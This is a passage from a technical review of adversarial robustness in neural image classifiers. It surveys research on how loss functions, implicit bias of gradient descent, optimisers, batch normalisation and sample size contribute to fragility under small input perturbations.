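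The theorem does not predict a small margin just because the features span few dimensions. If they lie on a line through the origin, every Δₖ is zero and the bound equals the best possible margin. The experiment measured only how many dimensions the features filled, so it does not show whether two-dimensional features lie along a line that misses the origin, as in the example above. *Position* (2026) also reports evidence that margins in this layer keep growing after the training error reaches zero.

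As an alternative, Nar and colleagues proposed differential training, which applies the loss to differences between points of opposite classes:

Σ log(1 + exp(−w·(xᵢ − yⱼ))),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a point xᵢ from one class and a point yⱼ from the other. In the example the only difference is (2, 0), so the weights point along the first coordinate. The bias drops out of the loss, and whoever trains the classifier sets it afterwards to put the boundary halfway. Nar and colleagues proved that this gives a linear classifier the largest possible margin on separable data.

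In networks, the same loss failed to produce a large margin in the input space. The earlier layers can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features, so a wide margin between features guarantees little about images. This weakens the original argument too, since the theorem concerns only the last layer. Nar and colleagues got better results by replacing the logarithm with a squared error,

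(w·φ(x) − w·φ(y) − 1)²,

where φ(x) stands for the features of x. Their partial explanation is that gradient descent on a squared error tends to find networks that are less sensitive to their inputs.

They tested this version on CIFAR-10 photographs of planes and horses. Its standard accuracy was 94.65%, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy. Projected gradient descent needed much larger changes to fool it, and accuracy under attack was almost the same on training and test images. A second gradient-based attack, by Carlini and Wagner, gave similar results.

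That is an impressive result for a method that doesn't train on attacked images, but it covers two classes and two standard attacks, and neither attack was designed for the new loss. It also doesn't separate the effect of using pairs from that of the squared error. Despite their paper's title, Nar and colleagues conceded that small margins are "not peculiar to the cross-entropy loss" and expected other well-known losses to fail too.

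### The scale of the scores

Once a network classifies its training data correctly, scaling up all its scores lowers the cross-entropy without moving the boundary. This is why the steep classifier in the earlier example, with points at −1 and +1 and a threshold at 0.99, had almost no loss. If the score could change no faster than the input, moving the threshold from 0.99 to the middle, at 0, would lower the average loss from 0.41 to 0.31.

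Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, studied networks with this kind of cap, called 1-Lipschitz networks. Dividing any network's scores by a large enough number satisfies the cap without changing its boundaries, so the cap doesn't limit which boundaries a network can draw. To show this, Béthune and colleagues trained a capped network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. With two classes, the size of a capped network's score is a lower bound on the ℓ2 margin.

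In a capped network, much depends on the temperature τ, a number that multiplies the score inside the loss:

−log σ(yτf(x)).

Here f(x) is the score, y is the label (+1 or −1) and σ is the logistic function. With a large τ, almost all the loss comes from points that are misclassified or very near the boundary, so training favours accuracy. With a small τ, the loss is nearly linear, so minimising it maximises the average yf(x), which favours large margins even if some points are misclassified. Béthune and colleagues found this trade-off on CIFAR-10. They describe ordinary networks as roughly equivalent to capped networks with τ going to infinity.

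On this view, cross-entropy can give either fragile or robust classifiers, and ordinary training gives fragile ones because it leaves the scale free. *LipSSD* (2026) uses the same temperature to trade accuracy against robustness in object detectors, which locate things in a picture as well as naming them. However, *LiST* (2026) analyses a standard way to correct a network's confidence, which divides its scores by a constant only after training. This makes the scores less sensitive to the input but leaves every margin unchanged.

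### Networks that ignore too much

Nar and colleagues focused on networks that react to changes they should ignore. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) raised the opposite problem in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, where they argued that cross-entropy lets networks ignore changes that matter.

Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can turn the list back into the image. The first numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. This worked for handwritten digits and for ImageNet photographs, where all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same while the subject of the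 picture changed. The network was about as accurate on ImageNet as some standard ones. A gradient-based version of the procedure had similar success against an ordinary ResNet-152.

These pictures aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the change can be any size and it alters a person's answer but not the model's. Jacobsen and colleagues traced them to the training loss. Cross-entropy rewards a network for scores that predict the label. Once a few features predict it well, using the others reduces the loss only slightly.

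One experiment tested the idea by adding a shortcut to MNIST. Each training digit got one extra pixel at the edge of the image, whose position indicated the class, and the test digits had no such pixel. Networks trained with cross-entropy made no errors on the training set but misclassified most of the test digits. In another version, the background texture indicated the class during training and was random at test time.

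Jacobsen and colleagues also tried a modified loss. They train a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers that the first one ignores, and train the network to make that prediction impossible, which pushes information about the class into the scores.

| Network and loss | Test error without the extra pixel | Test error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
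| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, modified loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

With the same architecture, the new loss reduced error by 22 percentage points in the pixel task and 14 in the texture task, but much of the failure remained. The argument also doesn't depend on the details of cross-entropy, since the extra pixel is enough to minimize any loss that measures only how well a network predicts the labels.

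Reducing sensitivity can make this problem worse. Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class but not the model's prediction. Some of these changes were within the perturbation limit. A loss that rewards stability everywhere can therefore train a model to keep its prediction even when the true class has changed.

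### Outputs that must sum to one

Cross-entropy is normally used with softmax, a function that turns the class scores into probabilities adding up to 1. A network with a softmax output therefore can't reject every class. If an attack lowers the probability of the right class, the probability of at least one other class has to rise.

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested whether this constraint matters by training two small networks on MNIST with the same settings. One used softmax, and the other gave each class its own probability between 0 and 1, with a matching form of cross-entropy, so the probabilities could sum to anything from 0 to 10.

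Without the constraint, the network was less confident on attacked digits. It was also more accurate when perturbations were below 0.1 per pixel, but less accurate when they were above 0.1. So the constraint seems to explain some of networks' confidence in these mistakes, but it doesn't explain why they make them.

Li and colleagues got a larger effect when they also replaced the final layer's linear weights with bell-shaped functions of the features. Accuracy on attacked digits then levelled off well above the usual design's. But they used only the one-step fast gradient sign attack, because a strong attack might have hidden the differences between models. Bell-shaped functions flatten away from their centres, so the gradient there may have been too weak to guide the attack.

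In their other experiments, robustness fell as they added classes, and it was highest when images of different classes were far apart compared with images of the same class. Li and colleagues concluded that geometric factors tend to be the more direct causes, and that statistical factors, such as the sum-to-one constraint, mainly magnify the effect.

### Replacement losses under stronger attacks

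If cross-entropy were the main cause, a better loss should make networks robust without adversarial training. Pang, Xu and colleagues reported something close to this in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They argued that because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, training lets the features drift outwards and spread thinly. Their replacement loss uses class centres fixed in advance, as far apart as possible, and minimises the squared distance between an image's features and the centre of its class.

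On CIFAR-10, the new loss reached 92.7% standard accuracy, almost the same as the 92.9% for cross-entropy. Under four versions of projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255, the new loss kept between 24.8% and 48.7% accuracy, while cross-entropy kept at most 3.7%. Pang and colleagues had adapted these attacks to their loss. They also tried an attack that uses no gradients, and accuracy fell from 57% to 37% as they increased the number of samples the attack took at each step.

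Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-evaluated thirteen published defences and chose this defence to represent the many attempts to replace cross-entropy. An attack better suited to the loss reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at almost the same budget, 0.031, so nearly all of the apparent robustness had come from earlier attacks failing. The network's highest class score was near 0 and the others were near −200, an unusual scale that standard attacks handle badly.

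Two other defences that changed the training objective fared no better:

- One trained several networks to output a binary code for each class, with no requirement that the outputs sum to one. Its reported accuracy was 57% at a budget of 0.031, and Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to under 5%. The original paper had also reported nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image a uniform grey.
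- The other added a term to cross-entropy that rewards a group of networks for differing in the probabilities they give to wrong classes. Its accuracy fell from 48.4% to 0% at a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual size.

Tramèr and colleagues said that some version of these ideas might still improve robustness. But adversarial training has worked much better. Croce and Hein tested ten published CIFAR-10 models, most of them adversarially trained, and these kept roughly 44% to 60% accuracy under strong attacks at 8/255. Adversarial training normally uses cross-entropy, so cross-entropy doesn't rule out that level of robustness.

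Theoretical results for linear models support the same conclusion. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that when gradient descent minimises the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, at worst-case points within an ℓ∞ budget, the weights tend towards the direction with the largest robust margin. Nar and colleagues had instead warned that adversarial training with cross-entropy would still leave the boundary close to the perturbed points.

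With three or more classes, the allowed change to an input that gives the highest cross-entropy may not cause an error, even when another allowed change does. Suppose one change leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes with 0.30 each. Another leaves the correct class with 0.45 and one wrong class with 0.55. The first has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second causes an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which maximising cross-entropy misses an adversarial example, but maximising a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score finds it. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) adds a smoothing term to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, and proves bounds that link the resulting losses to the robust error.

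A more direct approach is to include the margin in the loss. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compared two ways of doing this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The simpler method estimates an image's margin by dividing the gap between the top two scores by the slope of that gap, and adds a penalty to cross-entropy when the estimate is small. To save computation, it treats the slope as constant when updating the weights. A network can then appear to increase its margin by scaling up its scores, which doesn't move the decision boundary.

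The more elaborate method, DyART, searches for the nearest point on the boundary and calculates how a change in the weights would move it. Brooks and colleagues trained the same network with each method and with several mixtures of the two. These are the versions that did best against a single gradient attack:

| Training loss | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under one gradient attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
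|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| With the simple margin penalty | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With an exponential penalty, after a period of standard training | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The third version looked the most robust under one attack but had almost no robustness under AutoAttack. DyART's robustness was real, and Brooks and colleagues suspect that this is because its margin gradients are more accurate. However, DyART lowered standard accuracy by more than 16 points. It also keeps cross-entropy in its loss, and it closely resembles adversarial training because it searches for nearby boundary points during training.

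## Why gradient descent settles on fragile networks

When many networks fit the training examples perfectly, the optimiser's implicit bias determines which one training produces. In the linear example above, that bias produced a tilted boundary, although an upright one would also have fit the data. Theorists have proved that, for small ReLU networks and some data, gradient descent moves towards a fragile network even though a robust network of the same type fits the data equally well. Other proofs concern networks with random weights and may not apply to trained networks, because training changes the weights.

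### Margins in weight space

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer:

N(x) = Σ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Each term of the sum is one neuron, with input weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight vⱼ. The network is homogeneous, so doubling every weight and bias multiplies the output by four and leaves every decision unchanged. The decisions therefore depend only on the direction of θ, the vector of all weights and biases.

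Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) had worked out where this direction goes under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose the loss is logistic or exponential, and training reaches a point where it is low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on θ grows without limit, and its direction converges to a stationary point of this problem:

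minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, known as the KKT conditions, but it need not be a minimum, even locally.

For a linear classifier without a bias, this is the ordinary max-margin problem, and the smallest weights give the boundary furthest from the data. In a network, ‖θ‖ measures the size of all the parameters together. Small parameters don't guarantee a large margin in input space, because many neurons can respond to the same small change in the input.

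Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training points, each on its own coordinate axis at a distance of √d from the origin. With d = 100, each point has a 10 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and any two points are about 14 apart. Half the points are labeled positive and half negative.

A robust network for these points has one neuron per point, with weights in the direction of that point and a bias of −1 that keeps the neuron off except near that point. Moving a point by less than 5 affects only one neuron's contribution and can't reverse the network's answer.

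Halving the input weights and removing the biases gives a fragile network with the same outputs on the training points. Each point is now at the threshold of the other 99 neurons. If an attacker moves a positive point slightly towards all 50 negative points at once, 50 neurons switch on a little, and a change of length 2.83 takes the output from +1 to −1.

The squares of the parameters add up to 204 in the robust network and 101 in the fragile one, so the fragile network is the better solution to the max-margin problem. Almost all of the difference comes from the biases. As the dimension d grows, the robust network tolerates larger changes to the input, up to √d/2, but a change of size 2.83 can still reverse the fragile network's classification.

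### One perturbation for every training point

The robust construction works for any training points of length √d whose pairwise inner products are at most a fixed fraction c of d. Flipping the network's classification of any of these points requires a perturbation longer than (1 − c)√d/4. No network could improve on this by more than a constant factor, because points of length √d are at most 2√d apart.

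Vardi and colleagues then proved that if the training points are nearly orthogonal and not too numerous, every stationary point of the max-margin problem is fragile. One vector is enough to attack all m training examples:

z = η(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₘxₘ).

Subtracting z from any positive example, or adding z to any negative example, makes the network misclassify it. If each class has a fixed share of the examples, the length of z is at most of order √(d/m).

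The proof uses the first-order conditions, which imply that at a stationary point each neuron's input weights are a weighted sum of training examples. Examples from the class that the neuron pushes the output toward have a plus sign, and examples from the other class have a minus sign. When the examples are nearly orthogonal, subtracting z therefore lowers the input to every neuron that pushes the output toward the positive class and raises the input to every neuron that pushes it toward the negative class.

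Some of the negative neurons may start switched off, so the proof splits the move into two parts. The first brings every negative neuron to at least its threshold, and the second raises their total output by at least 2. The network's output on a positive training example is exactly 1, so the move lowers it to −1 or below.

The attack z is a sum of m nearly orthogonal vectors of length √d, scaled by a factor of order 1/m. The sum has a length of about √(md), so z has a length of about √(d/m). If the examples are exactly orthogonal and about as numerous as the dimensions allow, this length stays roughly constant as d grows. For random examples, the theorem allows only about √d of them, which gives z a length of about d^¼. In 10,000 dimensions that would be roughly 10, compared with 100 for the robust network, ignoring constants and logarithms.

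This theorem offers an explanation for why some perturbations are universal, meaning that the same change fools a network on many different images, and why attacks transfer between networks. The same z works on every training example, though its sign may need to change. Because z depends only on the training data, it also fools every network that gradient flow could reach from that data, whatever the network's width or starting weights.

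The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, though, and it concerns changes to the training examples, not to new ones. It also limits the number of training examples. Even if they were exactly orthogonal, inputs with 3,072 values would allow only about 1,000 of them, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, many of which resemble one another. Vardi and colleagues relaxed the limit so that it applies only to examples whose output is exactly ±1 at the stationary point, but their number is hard to predict.

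Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover. They trained networks on random points with random labels in d dimensions, with d up to 1,000, using between d^0.5 and d^1.5 examples. At least 92% of the examples ended up with outputs within 10% of the smallest, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d reversed the classification of all of these. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. But because the labels were random, these networks could only memorise the training set.

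### Clustered data and new examples

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei, Vardi and colleagues removed two of these limits by assuming that the data form clusters. Each of the k clusters has a label and a centre of length √d, where d is the input dimension, and its examples are the centre plus Gaussian noise. The centres must be nearly orthogonal, but the individual examples need not be, and the training set can be much larger than d. It must have at least k(ln d)² examples, or about 64 per cluster on average when d is 3,072, so that it very likely includes some from every cluster.

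Under these conditions, every stationary point of the max-margin problem classifies almost all new examples correctly, even if the network has far more parameters than there are training examples. This is the beneficial side of implicit bias, but the same networks are fragile on new examples. The perturbation is now a multiple of the sum of the cluster centres, each given the sign of its label, and its length is at most of order √(d/k). A robust network with one neuron per cluster would withstand perturbations of length √d/8.

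The fragility therefore grows with the number of clusters. With four times as many clusters, a perturbation half as large is enough. The perturbation is built from the cluster centres, so it also no longer depends on which examples were in the training set. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that some attacks transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. A perturbation tied to particular training examples would not explain that transfer.

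Frei and colleagues compare these networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, both classify new examples correctly, but reversing the nearest-neighbour classifier's answer takes a change to the input of order √d. I find this the most useful comparison in this line of work because both classifiers learn from the same data. The data are sufficient for robustness in this case, so the network's fragility comes from how it learns from them.

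The theorem still requires few clusters relative to the dimension. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images and clusters with a radius of only about 1, it allows at most nine clusters. The constants in such proofs are usually loose, so this limit reflects the proof technique more than the point where the effect stops. A greater concern is that a linear classifier can also separate these clusters, while it cannot separate most image classes.

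### Averaged features

Frei and colleagues proved that the trained network is fragile but did not say exactly what it computes. Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that when training starts from small weights, the neurons end up pointing at either the average of the positive cluster centres or the average of the negative ones.

The example with 100 points shows why gradient descent settles on such a network. Two neurons can classify all the points, one aligned with the average positive point and the other with the average negative point. With outputs of +1 and −1 on the training points, the squares of the parameters add up to only 3, compared with 204 for the robust network. But an input change of length 2.83 is enough to take the output from +1 to −1, because small steps towards each of the 50 negative points add up in the one neuron that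 responds to them all.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the conjecture in a similar setting, with exactly orthogonal centres and fixed output weights. Their proof follows gradient descent for a finite number of steps, so the fragility doesn't require infinitely long training. After enough steps, standard accuracy is nearly perfect and robust accuracy is nearly zero at a budget of order √(d/k). The proof assumes the dimension is at least of order k¹⁰, which for ten clusters would mean billions of input values. Li and colleagues still saw the same averaging in an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

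If averaging causes the fragility, labelling each training example with its cluster might prevent it. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the cluster, then turned its output into a two-class answer by subtracting the total probability of the negative clusters from that of the positive ones. They proved that gradient descent then aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and that the resulting classifier withstands input changes of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

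The finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues constructed another network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero, but is as fragile as the averaging network. Gradient descent doesn't settle on this network because, with the finer labels, its implicit bias favours the robust solution. Whether the bias is harmful or helpful therefore depends on the labels.

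To test the idea on photographs, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They kept the early layers of a trained ResNet-18 and trained a small network on top. When the small network was trained with two labels, its neurons aligned about equally with all five classes in their group, whereas with ten labels each neuron aligned mainly with one class. When they trained whole ResNet-18 networks from scratch, those trained with ten labels were also more robust at telling the two groups apart than those trained with two. The same was true for telling odd from even digits on MNIST.

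This is consistent with the finding in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* that robustness fell as classes were added. Those networks had to tell more classes apart, while Li and colleagues kept the final classification task the same. The improvement is limited in practice because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on all ten labels, and the ones described earlier had 0% robust accuracy at the usual budget. Averaging could still occur among finer features within each class, such as different poses or colours, but these experiments don't test that.

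### Changing the activation

Min and Vidal tried to change the bias without adding labels. They replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version, in which a neuron with weights w outputs

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between w and x, so p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. With p = 3, a neuron pointing 60° away from the input gives a quarter of the ordinary ReLU output, so a neuron pointing toward an average of several centres responds only weakly to each of them.

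The activation also changes how the neurons move during training. When the initial weights are small, the neurons first rotate while staying small, then grow. During the rotation, an ordinary ReLU neuron with a positive output weight is pulled equally towards every positive centre on its active side, so it tends towards their average. With p = 3, each centre's pull is also multiplied by the squared cosine of its angle to the neuron, so the closest centre has the strongest pull and the neuron tends to settle on it.

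Min and Vidal scale the centres to length 1, so that any two are √2 apart. The averaging classifier then fails at a perturbation of about 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters. The classifier with one neuron direction per centre withstands perturbations of up to about √2/2, half the distance between centres. For 100 clusters, these thresholds are 0.1 and 0.71.

They proved these figures for classifiers built by hand, and proved part of the account of how neurons rotate for a training set made up of the exact centres. They only conjectured that training would reach the robust classifier, supporting this with simulations of ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. A year later, Min and Vidal (2025) proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds an optimally robust classifier for such clusters, without any adversarial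 examples in training.

In the 2024 paper's tests on real images, networks with a larger p were more robust at telling odd MNIST digits from even ones, and slightly more accurate on unaltered digits. They were also more robust when classifying features that a pretrained network had extracted from photographs. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the gain on MNIST can't come from exactly the mechanism in the theory. Min and Vidal suspect that it occurs because the hidden layer preserves more varied patterns.

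The MNIST experiment used one attack from AutoAttack, the gradient attack with an adjustable step size, which is a reasonable test but narrower than the full AutoAttack set. Still, the theorems for clustered data show that the optimiser isn't solely responsible for fragility, because gradient flow on the same data can lead to a fragile or a robust network depending on the activation.

### How slowly the margin improves

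Even when training heads for a robust solution, it may not get close in a practical amount of time. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied the two-point problem used earlier to introduce the training objective, with a negative example at −1 and a positive one at +1. Their network has two ReLU neurons, one voting for each class:

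N(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

Once the network classifies both points correctly, gradient flow and gradient descent with ordinary steps converge to the ideal threshold of 0, where the margin is 1. But for almost every starting point, the gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the gap requires squaring t.

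The slowness comes from the loss. After each neuron has specialised in one of the points, the threshold is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, so the threshold approaches 0 only as the denominator grows. The gradient of the exponential loss shrinks exponentially as the scores rise, so the weights grow only like ln t.

Suppose the weights start at 2.8 and −0.2, both biases start at 0, and the step size is 0.05. Under the update rules, the threshold starts at the ideal value of 0, rises to about 0.21 after roughly 500 steps, and then slowly falls back toward 0. It is at 0.11 after a million steps and 0.05 after a trillion.

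Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with a standard random initialisation, and 2,368 of them learned to classify both points. In about a tenth of these, the numerator settled at 1 or more. To get within 0.01 of the best margin, those runs would need a denominator of about 100, which would take roughly e¹⁰⁰ steps, a number with more than 40 digits.

They conclude that larger networks are unlikely to escape the problem. I think slow convergence explains less about adversarial examples than this suggests. In the worked example, the margin never falls below about 0.79 and is back to 0.89 after a million steps, so only the last tenth of the margin is slow to recover. Photograph classifiers fail under changes that are tiny compared with the distance between classes, and a logarithmic delay in reaching the best margin doesn't obviously account for that. The fragility that Frei and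 colleagues describe, where the network that training converges to is itself fragile, seems a better explanation.

Faster methods exist for linear classifiers. If the step size grows as the loss falls, the gap can shrink like 1/t, and a method that also rescales the weights can shrink it exponentially. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps could switch ReLU neurons off permanently, and that the faster methods may not share gradient descent's bias.

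Adversarial training leads gradient descent to a different solution, but convergence is similarly slow. For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ budget, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* shows that the weights approach the direction with the largest robust margin at a rate of ln ln t / ln t, and that no better general rate is possible. The result holds for any constant step size, whereas an earlier proof needed steps exponentially small in the dimension.

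Large steps speed up standard training of a linear classifier, but they can fail to speed up adversarial training. For any number of steps T above a fixed minimum, the paper constructs a single training example on which the worst-case loss is still above a fixed constant after T steps, whatever the step size. The example has one large input value and many values smaller than the perturbation budget. The weights on the small values keep changing sign, and their combined effect cancels the progress on the large one. If training continues, the loss also rises infinitely often. This is an extreme case, since T = 100 requires 1.6 billion small input values, but it rules out any guarantee that covers all separable data.

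The same paper also tracked sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss as the weights change, in several kinds of network on CIFAR-10. In standard training, sharpness usually rose and then hovered around 2 divided by the step size. In adversarial training, it rose at first and then drifted downwards. Random perturbations of the images didn't cause this drift. The experiment shows that the worst-case objective alters the path of training. It doesn't measure how much robustness that adds, because sharpness describes sensitivity to the weights and not to the pixels.

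### Adam and batch normalisation

Most of these theorems concern plain gradient descent, but practitioners often use Adam. Adam rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, while Adam tends toward the one with the smallest maximum absolute weight. Adam's solution can be much worse than gradient descent's under an ℓ∞ attack, where the sum of the absolute weights determines the margin.

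Suppose a positive example has one input value of 1 and a hundred values of 0.01, and a negative example has the same values with negative signs. A classifier that used only the large value would have an ℓ∞ margin of 1. Gradient descent makes the weights proportional to the input values, so the margin is about 0.5. Adam gives all 101 inputs the same weight, which reduces the margin to about 0.02.

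In networks, by contrast, Adam can learn a better boundary than gradient descent. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, used data with a negative cluster on the left and two positive clusters at the upper and lower right. With gradient descent, a two-layer ReLU network learned a straight boundary based on the horizontal coordinate alone. With Adam, it learned a bent boundary that used both coordinates and was closer to the best possible one. Their proof covers a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient.

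They also trained networks on MNIST digits with a coloured patch correlated with the label. Adam gave larger margins overall and did better when the correlation was reversed at test time. These experiments measured reliance on misleading features rather than resistance to attacks, so they don't show that Adam makes image classifiers more robust to small perturbations. Together with the linear example, they suggest that no optimiser is most robust for all data and all budgets.

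The evidence on batch normalisation is more direct. This common technique subtracts from each neuron's input its average over the current batch of training examples, then divides by the standard deviation, which usually speeds up training. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with and without it under projected gradient descent attacks. In the ImageNet figures, an answer is correct if the right class is among the network's top five.

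| Network and data | Standard accuracy without and with batch normalisation | Accuracy under attack without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| VGG8, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) | 92.6% and 94.5% | 27.1% and 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% and 88.7% | 52.9% and 35.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% and 95.9% | 20.3% and 14.9% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 90.4% and 91.5% | 32.8% and 22.0% |

In each case batch normalisation raised standard accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy under attack by much more. It allows a higher learning rate, but raising the rate tenfold on CIFAR-10 did not restore the lost robustness. The accuracies under attack look high for undefended networks because the attacks were weak. Galloway and colleagues rescaled the inputs to unit variance before applying a perturbation budget of 0.03, so on CIFAR-10 the budget was roughly 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

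Galloway and colleagues argue that robustness is lost because normalising each layer discards information about how far apart examples are, so the network can no longer separate clear cases from ambiguous ones by a wide margin. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, instead attribute the loss of robustness to the averages that the network stores during training and uses afterwards. Attacked images shift the inputs to the normalisation step, so the stored averages no longer match them. When Awais and colleagues recalculated the averages from the batch under test, the extra vulnerability disappeared.

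If Awais and colleagues are right, much of the damage occurs when the network is in use and isn't caused by the trained weights. Their test needs a large batch of inputs at a time, which is a practical drawback. It also makes the network's answer for one image depend on the others in the batch, which could make attacks harder without making the network more stable.

Earlier work had linked input dimension, the number of values in an input, to adversarial vulnerability in networks that used batch normalisation. When Galloway and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the link disappeared. At least some of the apparent effect of dimension in those networks therefore came from how they were trained.

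## How many examples robust classification needs

In the clustered data that Frei and colleagues studied, the training examples were enough to learn a robust classifier, but gradient descent didn't find one. In other cases, there are too few examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but no algorithm can learn a robust one without many more, whatever its objective or optimiser.

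### Two Gaussian classes

The task has two equally common classes, labeled +1 and −1. The positive class has mean θ, a vector of d numbers with Euclidean length √d, and the negative class has mean −θ. Each example is its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The learner doesn't know θ. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^¼, which keeps the task just easy enough to learn from one example.

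The classifier is linear. It multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get the weights w, and predicts the sign of w·x. With n examples, the weights are θ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n.

Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 4. With one training example, each weight is the correct ±1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 4, so it has the right sign only about 60% of the time. The classifier is still almost perfect on unaltered inputs. A new positive example scores 10,000 on average, because each of its 10,000 values contributes an average of 1. The noise mostly cancels out, so the score has a standard deviation of only about 1,650. The classifier errs only when the score is negative, which is about six standard deviations below the average.

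Under attack the noise no longer cancels. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5‖w‖₁, and noise makes the absolute weights larger on average, whichever way it points. Here their average is about 3.3 instead of 1. The attack therefore subtracts about 16,500, which takes a typical score from 10,000 to −6,500. More examples shrink the noise in the weights:

| Training examples | Spread of the score | Amount the attack subtracts | Robust accuracy |
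|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,650 | 16,500 | nearly 0% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 12,000 | about 5% |
| 4 | 890 | 9,000 | about 87% |
| 16 | 570 | 5,800 | nearly 100% |
| Unlimited | 400 | 5,000 | nearly 100% |

Standard accuracy is close to 100% in every row.

The same calculation gives the general rule. The sum of the absolute weights is at most √d times their Euclidean length, or about d√(1 + σ²/n), and the average score is d. The attack fails on a typical example if

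ε√(1 + σ²/n) < 1,

which holds once n exceeds ε²σ²/(1 − ε²). Since σ² grows like √d, a small constant budget ε requires on the order of ε²√d examples. If the dimension rises a hundredfold, the number of examples rises tenfold. For budgets below about ¼d^−¼, one example is enough for robustness as well.

### Why no algorithm can do much better

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method can reduce the number of examples that averaging needs by more than a factor of order log d. In their proof, they drew the entries of θ from a standard normal distribution and analyzed the task from the learner's point of view.

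After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is some vector m. As far as the learner can tell, new positive examples are scattered around m, and new negative examples in the same way around −m. If no entry of m is larger than ε, an attacker can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution around zero, and any classifier based on those n examples is wrong half the time on average.

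The largest entry of m is about √(n/(σ² + n)) × √(2 ln d). It stays within the budget until n reaches roughly

ε²σ² / (2 ln d),

which is of order ε²√d/log d. Like the single perturbation that Vardi and colleagues constructed, this one depends only on the training data. It therefore fools every algorithm trained on those examples, which is another possible reason why attacks transfer between models.

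The lower bound restricts learning only in very high dimensions. In the case with 10,000 values, it rules out learning from about a fifth of an example, which is no restriction. With 100 million values and noise of 40, one example still gives an accurate classifier, but no algorithm can do much better than guessing under attack with ten examples, and averaging needs about 300 for robust classification.

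Higher dimension makes robust classification harder in this task, as the geometric account would predict, but only because it raises the number of examples needed. A robust classifier exists in every dimension, and a learner with enough data finds it.

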